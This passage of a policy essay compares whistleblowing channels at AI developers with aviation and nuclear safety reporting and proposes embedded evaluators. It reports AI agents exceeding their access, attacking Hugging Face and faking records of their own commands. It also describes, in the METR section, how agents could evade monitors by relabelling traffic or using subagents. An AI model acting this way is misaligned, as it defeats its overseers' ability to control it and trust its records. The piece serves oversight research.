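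But the channel covers only breaches of one policy, which is why AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called an earlier version partial. The covered policy deals with catastrophic risks, so the engineer's coding agent might well fall outside it. It also now contains fewer promises that Anthropic could break. Since February 2026, the company has put many of its safety plans into a public roadmap whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments", so an employee who sees Anthropic miss one of these goals may have no breach to report.

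In March, Anthropic announced a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help people who are unsure, and it is less daunting than making an accusation. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models, so an employee who reports a questionable release to him may be complaining about a decision he approved. She can choose another recipient, but she is guaranteed a board member only if the report concerns the officer's conduct, and it is unclear whether approving a release counts.

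Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the unredacted version of each report on the risks of its models, and they can object if they think the public version leaves out something important. This makes it harder for a few executives to keep an uncomfortable finding to themselves. But the research on bystanders suggests that each employee may assume somebody else will object.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The Trust receives regular briefings on the risk reports and can require an external review of a report. It could therefore question a risk that executives had knowingly accepted, which OpenAI's Compliance team is not set up to do. But the policy doesn't include a way for staff to take a complaint to the Trust.

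### Other developers

Google DeepMind and xAI have disclosed some details of their channels in answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. As described, Google DeepMind's channels are the strongest of any developer's. It appears to have told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the reporter may go to the board or senior leaders, or to a regulator. But outsiders can't check these answers, because Google publishes only a general code of conduct and keeps its more detailed policies internal.

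xAI claimed much less. Of the kinds of concern the institute listed, its policy covered only violations of the law, and it set no deadlines. This fits poorly with xAI's published safety framework, in which, according to Stelling and colleagues, the company promises to protect people who report breaches of the framework. An xAI engineer worried about a dangerous but legal model would need to know which document takes precedence.

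Microsoft's AI framework directs staff to the company's existing reporting channels. Meta has disclosed that it has a whistleblowing policy but has not published it. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied when Transformer asked whether they would be willing to publish their whistleblowing policies.

The table compares the channels. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from the companies' own answers, which predate OpenAI's 2026 policy. The entries for Anthropic are based on its main policy, and a separate document on reporting breaches may be more specific.

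| Channel | Who receives a concern | Independent of management? | Deadline | Anonymous? | Appeal | Direct route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concerns | Compliance | Unclear | None | Yes | None stated | No, Compliance decides |
| OpenAI, misconduct | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or Security | Unclear, but a check for conflicts of interest | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | Yes | None stated | No, but the audit committee may be told |
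| Anthropic, policy breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Only if a board member receives the report | "Promptly" | Yes | None stated | Only for reports about the officer |
| Google DeepMind | Several, including Compliance, an ethics officer and an outside party | Yes, by its own account | 7, 30 and 90 days | Yes | Escalation if a deadline passes | Yes |
| xAI | Managers, Legal, HR or a regulator | Yes, by its own account | None | Yes, without specified technical safeguards | Not public | None listed |
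| Microsoft | Existing company channels | Not stated in its AI framework | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The staff who handle whistleblowing reports at AI companies may be less independent than the companies claim. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that these staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission, but those staff may still depend on the chief executive for promotion.

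Employees of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet have one direct route to their boards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of a listed American company to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. An engineer at Meta who thinks the company has overstated its revenue can therefore reach the directors. The Act doesn't require a similar route for complaints that a model is dangerous, although a company could easily extend the existing one to cover them.

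### How outsiders rated the channels

Outside assessors have reached different conclusions about these channels, mainly because they looked at different documents. AIWI produced the most detailed assessment of OpenAI's policy. It measured the 2024 version against international whistleblowing standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. Lawyers and scholars helped, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who co-wrote the study of the British advice line. AIWI then checked whether the 2026 version had adopted its recommendations.

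AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The main improvements were the central role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the deadlines. The 2024 version gave the legal team a large role in handling reports, which was awkward because that team's first duty is to protect the company. AIWI still couldn't tell how independent Compliance was from the lawyers and executives. It also found no appeal process, no way for staff to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and no commitment to several duties under California's new AI law, such as monthly updates.

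In this preliminary review, AIWI checked OpenAI's progress against AIWI's own advice. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the advice arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes. AIWI also credited OpenAI for its deadlines without noting that they appear only in the section on misconduct.

AIWI's *AI Companies* rated how open six developers were about their internal reporting systems, without judging how good the systems were. All six had disclosed that they had a policy. The page counted only OpenAI as having made its policy and system public, and none of the six published what happened to the reports it received. The page is undated and may not fully reflect what Anthropic has published since December 2025.

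The Future of Life Institute includes whistleblowing in its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives developers letter grades on 33 indicators across six areas. A company's grade therefore reflects much more than its reporting channel. The panel also relies partly on companies' own answers, which can be more favorable than an outsider's assessment. AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The study assessed Google as a whole, so it doesn't prove that Google DeepMind's answers were wrong, but it is a reason to want to see its whistleblowing policy.

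Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its "speak-up culture", Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. They scored companies' main safety frameworks and excluded separate whistleblowing policies, so OpenAI got no credit for its whistleblowing policy, which AIWI considers the most comprehensive in the industry. OpenAI's score therefore doesn't reliably show what its employees can do today to raise concerns. Anthropic's score was based on version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer current.

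The study is more informative about the committees that might receive a concern. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group and 90% for board oversight, the joint highest for any developer. It scored 50% for its ability to challenge management, because its leadership can make decisions without the advisory group. Anthropic scored 25% for its ability to challenge management and 25% for its board's oversight of risk, but 75% for having another oversight body, the Trust. One reviewer assigned these scores and two others checked them, but the boundary between 25% and 50% is still a matter of judgement.

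All these assessments cover what companies have written down or claimed. To judge whether the channels work, outsiders would need to know how many concerns each company received, how long it took to answer, and how many changed a decision. AIWI notes that 54% of the companies in a Dutch study published some figures on whistleblowing cases, so some disclosure is feasible. It also cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, in which firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This doesn't prove that reporting prevents trouble, since well-run companies may attract more reports. But a high number need not reflect badly on a developer, and a very low one could mean that staff don't trust the channel.

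Many current and former insiders interviewed by AIWI did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. These people may be unusually worried, since they chose to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. A company could anonymously ask all its staff whether they know where to take a concern and would be willing to do so.

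### GPT-4 in India and GPT-6.1 Astra

An early test of an OpenAI model illustrates how much depends on whether a concern reaches the right body. In late 2022, Microsoft tried out an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board to review new models before release, but the board had not approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

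OpenAI's own board did not know either. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey recounts that the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

The 2026 test should easily cover a case like this, because the right decision makers had made no decision. But someone would first have to report it, and Compliance would have to send it to the board's committee. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the directors would have heard about the report within about three months. The employee in the corridor told a director sooner, but only because he or she happened to meet one and was willing to speak. A direct route to the board would let employees do this without a chance encounter.

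In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Evidence of danger reached people who could stop the release, and they did, although the delay was probably expensive.

This is a clear improvement on 2022, when a release went ahead before the safety board had considered it. But by September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company had twice paused training, and politicians were asking questions, so releasing a model known to exceed its limits would have been hard to defend. OpenAI's handling of a similar test result in a quiet year would be more revealing.

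We also learn little from the decision about the Raising Concerns Policy, because the warning came from the company's planned tests. An employee whose worry no test has confirmed still has to persuade a colleague or Compliance. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally.

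## Confidential reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Most reporting channels at AI companies lead to people who work for the company. American pilots and nuclear workers can also report to a federal agency that protects their identities. In aviation, NASA collects thousands of reports a month so that the whole industry can learn from small mistakes. In nuclear power, the NRC tries to determine whether an individual worker's concern is right.

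### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

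The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which studied human error and had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA helps to pay for it, but ASRS analysts are not allowed to have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

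Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. Suppose a first officer misreads a chart and levels off at the wrong altitude. She fills in a form with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts screen it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and group it with any other reports of the same event. If it needs closer study, one of them may phone her. NASA then deletes anything that could identify her or anyone else involved, sends the strip back to her with a date stamp, and destroys the original report. Because NASA keeps no copy of the strip, it can't ask her anything further, and nobody can force it to reveal her name. The FAA stated in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

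The returned strip may also save her licence from suspension. If the FAA hears of her mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can still find that she broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't fine or suspend her if the mistake was inadvertent, she has had no violation found against her in the past five years, and she sent her report within ten days of the mistake or of when she should have noticed it. After such a finding, she could lose this protection for the next five years.

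The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or events that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. Reports of accidents and crimes also aren't confidential. NASA forwards them, with names, to the investigating authorities and advises people not to submit them. ASRS can be lenient partly because it deals with mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it. They issue a bulletin when time is critical and a "For Your Information" notice when it isn't, and discuss some cases with the FAA in a monthly call. In 2023, they issued a notice about a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits to land, that ran in different directions on the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart. An FAA office arranged to correct the charts. NASA couldn't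 have ordered the correction, because it has no direct authority over safety problems.

### What the number of reports can't measure

NASA's confidential reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Its anniversary newsletter says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although the same issue records only 8,846 for February 2026. It is unclear how thoroughly the staff can study so many. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997, and only 20% of reports were fully processed.

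Even if NASA processed every report perfectly, the reports wouldn't show how often pilots make a given mistake. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for that, but nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. If pilots make 1,000 altitude mistakes one year and report 30% of them, NASA gets 300 reports. If they make 800 the next year and report half, it gets 400, so reports rise even though pilots made fewer mistakes.

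Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for small operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several possible explanations, including the season, better safety and lower participation. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) suggests that lower participation may be the more likely explanation, since reporting to NASA had stayed high. Several people may also report the same event. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* records 2,079 reports about 1,458 events that year.

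The waiver probably distorts the sample too, because a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that a controller saw. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. The reports are much better for discovering that a problem exists and how it arises, as when a single report led someone to compare the two charts.

The foundation's programme is one of the Aviation Safety Action Programs, which airlines run for their own staff. A committee from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and agrees on a remedy. The reporter's identity is less hidden from the regulator than if she had reported to NASA, but her report reaches people who can change the company's training. In Britain, an independent charity runs CHIRP, a confidential programme dating from 1982. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP can take up her concern with the airline or regulator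 without naming her.

### How the NRC settles a concern

A nuclear worker who thinks a valve is faulty needs someone to inspect it, and would normally tell her supervisor first. Many plants also have an employee concerns programme, an office outside the chain of command that looks into problems staff don't want to raise with their managers. If she doesn't want to use either route, or neither works, she can report the problem to the NRC, which calls such a report an allegation. The NRC's own staff have a separate process for formal dissent.

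The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets no minimum level of seriousness for accepting an allegation, according to its *Management of Allegations* (2024). Any NRC employee who receives an allegation must pass it promptly to a coordinator, who convenes a review board. The board may order an inspection or investigation, ask the plant's owner to look into the concern, refer it to another agency, or take no action. If the danger is urgent, the NRC contacts the owner immediately. It aims to finish within six months when a concern is fairly simple and doesn't involve wrongdoing or retaliation, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. The NRC updates the worker who raised the concern if the review takes longer, and shares its conclusions when the review ends.

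| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | NRC allegation process |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Learn about hazards | Resolve a specific concern |
| Recipient | NASA, which can't punish anyone | The regulator |
| Who knows the reporter's name | NASA, until it returns the strip | NRC staff who need to know |
| Time target | Screening within five working days | Evaluation within six months for simpler concerns |
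| What the reporter gets | Proof of filing and perhaps a waiver | An answer |
| Power to order a fix | None | Yes |

The NRC has to keep the worker's name to answer her, so it can't protect her as fully as NASA protects a pilot. The inspectors who check her concern usually don't know who raised it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. But the NRC may disclose her name if public safety, a court order or a freedom of information request requires it. If a caller wants to stay anonymous but their number shows on the phone, staff are supposed to record it and tell the caller they have it. Telling callers this is better than falsely promising them anonymity, though it may scare some of them off.

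The NRC also relies heavily on the companies it regulates for answers to allegations. Around 2009, POGO, an American group that monitors government, objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response". The current directive is milder, but staff must still ask the plant's owner for information when possible and appropriate. This makes sense because the owner has the equipment and records, but if a worker went to the NRC because her managers ignored her, those same managers may help write the response.

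NRC rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbids plants and their contractors from punishing workers for raising safety concerns with them or the agency. It also bars agreements that would stop workers from raising such concerns, like those that caused the row at OpenAI in 2024. The NRC can penalise the company but can't reinstate the worker. Under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the worker can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and the department can order reinstatement and back pay.

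These protections are hard to use. The NRC normally won't investigate retaliation if the worker wants to stay anonymous, because it would have to ask her employer about her. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 shows that the agency received 261 allegations that year, and that retaliation was among the most common subjects. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not substantiated any of that year's retaliation complaints, though most of those that merited investigation were still open.

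### Millstone and Saint Lucie

In the early 1990s, George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, noticed that the plant routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. The safety case for the pool assumed it would normally move only about a third. He pressed the owner, Northeast Utilities, for years before he joined a petition to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in August 1995. NRC staff had known of the practice and let it continue. The story reached the cover of *Time* magazine in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down.

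An NRC review found that managers at Millstone had been intolerant of dissent for years. In October 1996, the agency ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent organisation, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. Little Harbor Consultants took the job, interviewed staff and reported on whether they were willing to speak up. The NRC's commissioners had to approve any restart. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, and the third closed permanently.

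The order treated employees' willingness to speak as a condition for running a reactor, like a working pump. This gave Northeast Utilities a strong reason to improve, because each month of delay cost it money. The order also left the judgement to people the plant's managers didn't supervise.

The NRC now counts allegations from each plant to look for similar problems. The Saint Lucie plant in Florida produced four from on-site sources in 2023 and 20 in 2024. A count proves little by itself, for the same reasons as in aviation, so the NRC investigated the increase. Its team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The 12 people interviewed in other departments felt free to raise concerns, but most hesitated to use the employee concerns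 programme. A follow-up inspection in March 2025 identified no new problems with the safety culture. According to the NRC, allegations from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025.

### Boeing's reporting channels

Boeing had reporting channels too, including one called Speak Up. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress required an independent review of the company's safety culture. An expert panel with members from industry, unions, NASA and the FAA surveyed employees, interviewed more than 250 people, and read over 4,000 pages of company documents before publishing its findings in February 2024.

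The panel found that senior managers and the rest of the company had different views of the safety culture. Employees were confused about which reporting system to use and when, and some doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of engineers who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which made interference less likely. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

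A month before the panel reported, the plug filling an unused doorway had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing then urged staff to speak up, and said that submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500% higher than a year earlier. Dangers in its factories are very unlikely to have increased sixfold in a year, so many of those concerns had probably existed before, but employees had either not known where to take them or not thought it worthwhile.

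### What AI has and lacks

ASRS worked because pilots trusted the organisation that received their reports. No organisation has publicly taken on this role for staff across the frontier AI developers. A government AI institute with no power to punish companies could do it, as could a university or a charity like the one behind CHIRP. The organisation would need staff who understand the technology but don't work for a developer. They may be hard to recruit while developers pay so well, and retired frontier AI engineers are harder to find than retired pilots.

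Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in preventing accidents, because they would be on board. Airlines share some of that interest, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers on all of them. AI developers have begun to see incidents at other companies in a similar way, as the attack on Hugging Face brought scrutiny to the whole industry. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But developers are racing one another, and an engineer may lose more from a delayed launch than from an incident that harms strangers.

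Reports are most useful when different companies have similar incidents. An altitude mistake means much the same thing at every airline, so analysts can sort thousands of them into categories. Some AI incidents are already this similar, such as the break-ins by models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Any company would recognise an agent using a password nobody gave it, but a vague suspicion that a model is hiding its abilities would be much harder to compare across companies.

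The last requirement is someone able to act on the reports. NASA can rely on the FAA to change a chart or a procedure, and the NRC can order changes itself. Government powers over frontier AI are newer and vary by jurisdiction. A reporting body could still alert developers, but they would be free to ignore it.

The FAA's waiver would be harder to copy in AI. It works because pilots fear the FAA, which can promise not to suspend them. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and mostly fear their employers. A reporting body can't stop a company from passing someone over for promotion, although laws protecting AI whistleblowers may help. A regulator could instead offer leniency to companies that promptly report honest mistakes. It would need to exclude deliberate or repeated violations, as the FAA does, or a company could escape penalties for a risk it had knowingly taken by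 reporting it.

The reporter's identity would also be harder to conceal than in aviation. Hundreds of pilots might have made the same altitude mistake in a month, but only a few people could have reported the coding agent. The body could wait until it had several similar reports and publish only what they had in common, though others would then learn about the problem later.

Neither kind of system would have stopped that agent on Tuesday night. Five working days is quick for screening a report, but far too slow to stop an agent that acts every two seconds. Confidential reporting would help later, by warning other companies to check for stray passwords.

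### Proposals, trade secrets and security

Several proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers report AI harms to the government and that users be able to report them voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports within one system. Voluntary reports could reveal problems that the people drafting the mandatory rules had not foreseen.

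MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. The scheme lets organisations exchange anonymised accounts of AI systems being attacked or failing. MITRE has relevant experience because it also runs a programme in which airlines pool safety data. But the AI scheme is mainly for organisations that want to protect their systems, and is less suited to an engineer worried about what her employer is building.

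California has gone further with companies. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. However, the definition of a critical incident is narrow, and what the engineer's coding agent did would probably not qualify. None of these arrangements gives her a confidential way, like the one NASA offers pilots, to report a near miss that her company has no duty to disclose.

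Developers object that incident reports could reveal trade secrets, such as how they train models or what their monitors check for. California's law partly addresses this by requiring the emergency office to weigh trade secrets and security before it passes a report to other agencies. Much of this detail is also unnecessary in a report. Another developer could learn what to check, but not how the model was trained, from a report like this: "An agent found a password in a configuration file and used it to read storage outside its task, and no monitor raised an alert."

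Security is the stronger objection. A collection of reports about unfixed weaknesses and dangerous capabilities would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and careful wording doesn't help if the weakness itself is the secret. NASA's practice of destroying original reports would limit what a thief could take. For the most dangerous material, the body would need something closer to the NRC's practice of arranging a secure way for a worker to hand over security-related information. The body could alert the affected companies privately and publish only after they had fixed the problem.

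A trial scheme could avoid most of these difficulties by at first accepting only reports of agents gaining access nobody gave them. A two-sentence alert about the message board that OpenAI's team noticed in May 2026 would have revealed very little, and other developers could have checked their own systems for something similar that week.

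## Outside evaluators and regulators with power to act

NASA's analysts can warn every airline about a hazard, but they can't make anyone fix it. An engineer whose company has rejected her concern needs someone who understands the problem and can force the company to address it. American nuclear plants have had people on site who roughly fit that role since the late 1970s.

### Resident inspectors

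According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), every American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, who work for the government. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed known problems. They also ask workers about their safety concerns and can take allegations on the spot. They inspect on some nights and weekends too, and the NRC sends specialists in subjects such as fire protection to help.

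Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.70, reproduced by FindLaw, a nuclear plant must give its inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear their visitors. Inspectors who have passed the security and radiation checks get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, which makes it harder for a crew to hide a skipped check.

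Inspectors usually live near the plant, and their neighbours may work there. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships, and limits them to seven years at one plant. The agency loses some expertise when an inspector who has spent years learning about a plant has to leave, and inspectors can still become friends with employees within seven years.

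An agency can also overrule its own inspector. The NRC rejected Michael Peck's view of Diablo Canyon's licence when he was the plant's senior resident inspector.

### From a finding to an order

Suppose an inspector at a nuclear plant finds that a backup pump won't start. She promptly tells the plant's operators so they can repair it, and also tells her own managers. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) describes how the agency then grades the finding by risk, from green (lowest) through white and yellow to red. The agency normally just records a green violation and leaves the plant to correct it.

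For a more serious problem, the NRC can send a notice of violation. Under eCFR's *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order, or for Modification, Suspension, or Revocation*, the company usually has 20 days to explain what it has done, what it will do next and when it will fully comply. If the reply is inadequate, the NRC can demand answers under oath, or issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes the plant's licence.

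The company can ask for a hearing, which might take months, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. The company may argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and NRC staff must then show adequate evidence. The official who hears the challenge can't suspend the order in the meantime, so the reactor stays off.

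This power matters far more than the NRC's fines, which can't exceed $372,240 per violation per day. The 1,000-megawatt reactor in the earlier example earned $960,000 a day, so the largest daily fine for one violation would equal about nine hours of revenue. An owner who cared only about money would pay it and keep the reactor running.

Members of the public can also petition the NRC to order a plant to act. The responsible office must begin proceedings or explain in writing why it won't, but its only deadline is "a reasonable time". If the office refuses, the petitioner can't ask the commissioners to review the decision, although the commissioners may choose to review it themselves.

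Even a strong power is effective only if the regulator is willing to use it. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but the agency compromised with the owner instead.

### A proposal for evaluators inside AI developers

American law doesn't require AI developers to host inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers voluntarily host embedded evaluators and give them much the same access as the developers' own risk assessors. The evaluators could test the monitoring systems directly, interview staff, attend meetings and read incident logs. The developer would grant requests for relevant information unless it gave a specific reason for refusing.

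The paper recommends that evaluators start by assessing how well a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents can reach, and whether its models behave as intended. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, because a developer may change its models and safeguards every few weeks, and that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, with a timetable, and its reasons for declining the others.

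If evaluators found something serious, they would first take it to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. But that employee might have reasons to play down an awkward finding, or might lack the authority to insist on an expensive remedy.

Serious or unresolved concerns would therefore go to the board or another oversight body. The paper names OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples. This would give evaluators a direct route that neither company's published policy gives its staff. The route would work only if the body was independent and could compel management to act. The paper does not specify how serious a concern must be to be sent there. An evaluator who leaves after three weeks may not learn until the next visit that nobody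 fixed the problem.

In exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent danger, the evaluators would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. They and the developer would agree beforehand on the threshold, the recipient and anything that had to stay secret. According to the paper, this step probably cannot be set up while assessments remain voluntary. A report could expose a developer to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and a developer that fears these can decline to host evaluators. So the paper recommends the first two steps now and treats the third as an extension to pursue alongside them.

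That order is sensible if the alternative is no evaluators at all. But a developer that admits only evaluators who can't report to the government still makes the final decision on every finding. If its board knowingly accepts a risk to outsiders, the evaluators can publish what the agreement allows but can't take the matter to anyone else.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses.

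Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring also missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day after METR found it. Simple tricks also reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR had warned them about the attack.

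Those results are a good argument for giving outsiders access, since one person found all this in less than a month. They also show how much an evaluator can achieve without formal power, at least when a bug is easy to fix and the company wants to fix it. METR's public report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

The pilot apparently didn't test whether a monitor's alerts reached a human reviewer in time to prevent harm, since METR's account doesn't mention it. A later filter may discard an alert, or a reviewer may not open it until the next morning. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the stages where software summarises alerts and people review them, and that it sometimes changes its filters without measuring what they now miss.

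The untested stages could matter as much as the monitor. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of the harmful behaviour in its tests. Suppose the true figure is 80%, later filters keep 90% of those alerts, and reviewers reach 70% of the alerts that are kept in time to act. The company would then stop about half of the dangerous actions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The 90% and 70% are invented, but an evaluator with access to the queue could replace them with real figures. On 27 June 2026, an OpenAI alert reached people who let the evaluation continue, which suggests that such a test should also cover what reviewers decide.

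### The review after the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out the second embedded assessment in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, because they had found new questions and gaps in the data while drafting their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

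Nobody could read all that in six days. Reading the message board alone, at ten seconds an entry, would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. The reviewers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. That is a lot for a non-profit, but at most a tenth of what experts think OpenAI spent on computing power for its own investigation.

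The evidence was also incomplete. The reviewers estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, partly because the machines had reset. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. The reviewers couldn't question the model involved or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. Evaluators already in place before the attack might have arranged better access and known which records to distrust.

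The review was still valuable because it gave outsiders a description of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI had not written. But OpenAI chose the dates under review, held the evidence and could redact the report.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

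*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, described only two embedded assessments of frontier developers, the pilot and the Hugging Face review. The commitments were therefore promises by chief executives about future work. Amodei's commitment is the firmer of the two because it specifies a continuing presence. Neither commitment is legally binding, and Anthropic had already dropped a well-known safety pledge in February.

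### Which governments can compel action

The European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A company that refuses any of these demands can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

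A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. But the Act doesn't expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run, and because it exempts research and testing, it is unclear how far the Commission can act on incidents inside a developer.

American states rely mainly on disclosure. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, developers must submit incident reports and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer arranges another reasonable schedule. Covering internal use is unusual, because most rules begin to apply when a company releases a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident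 reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

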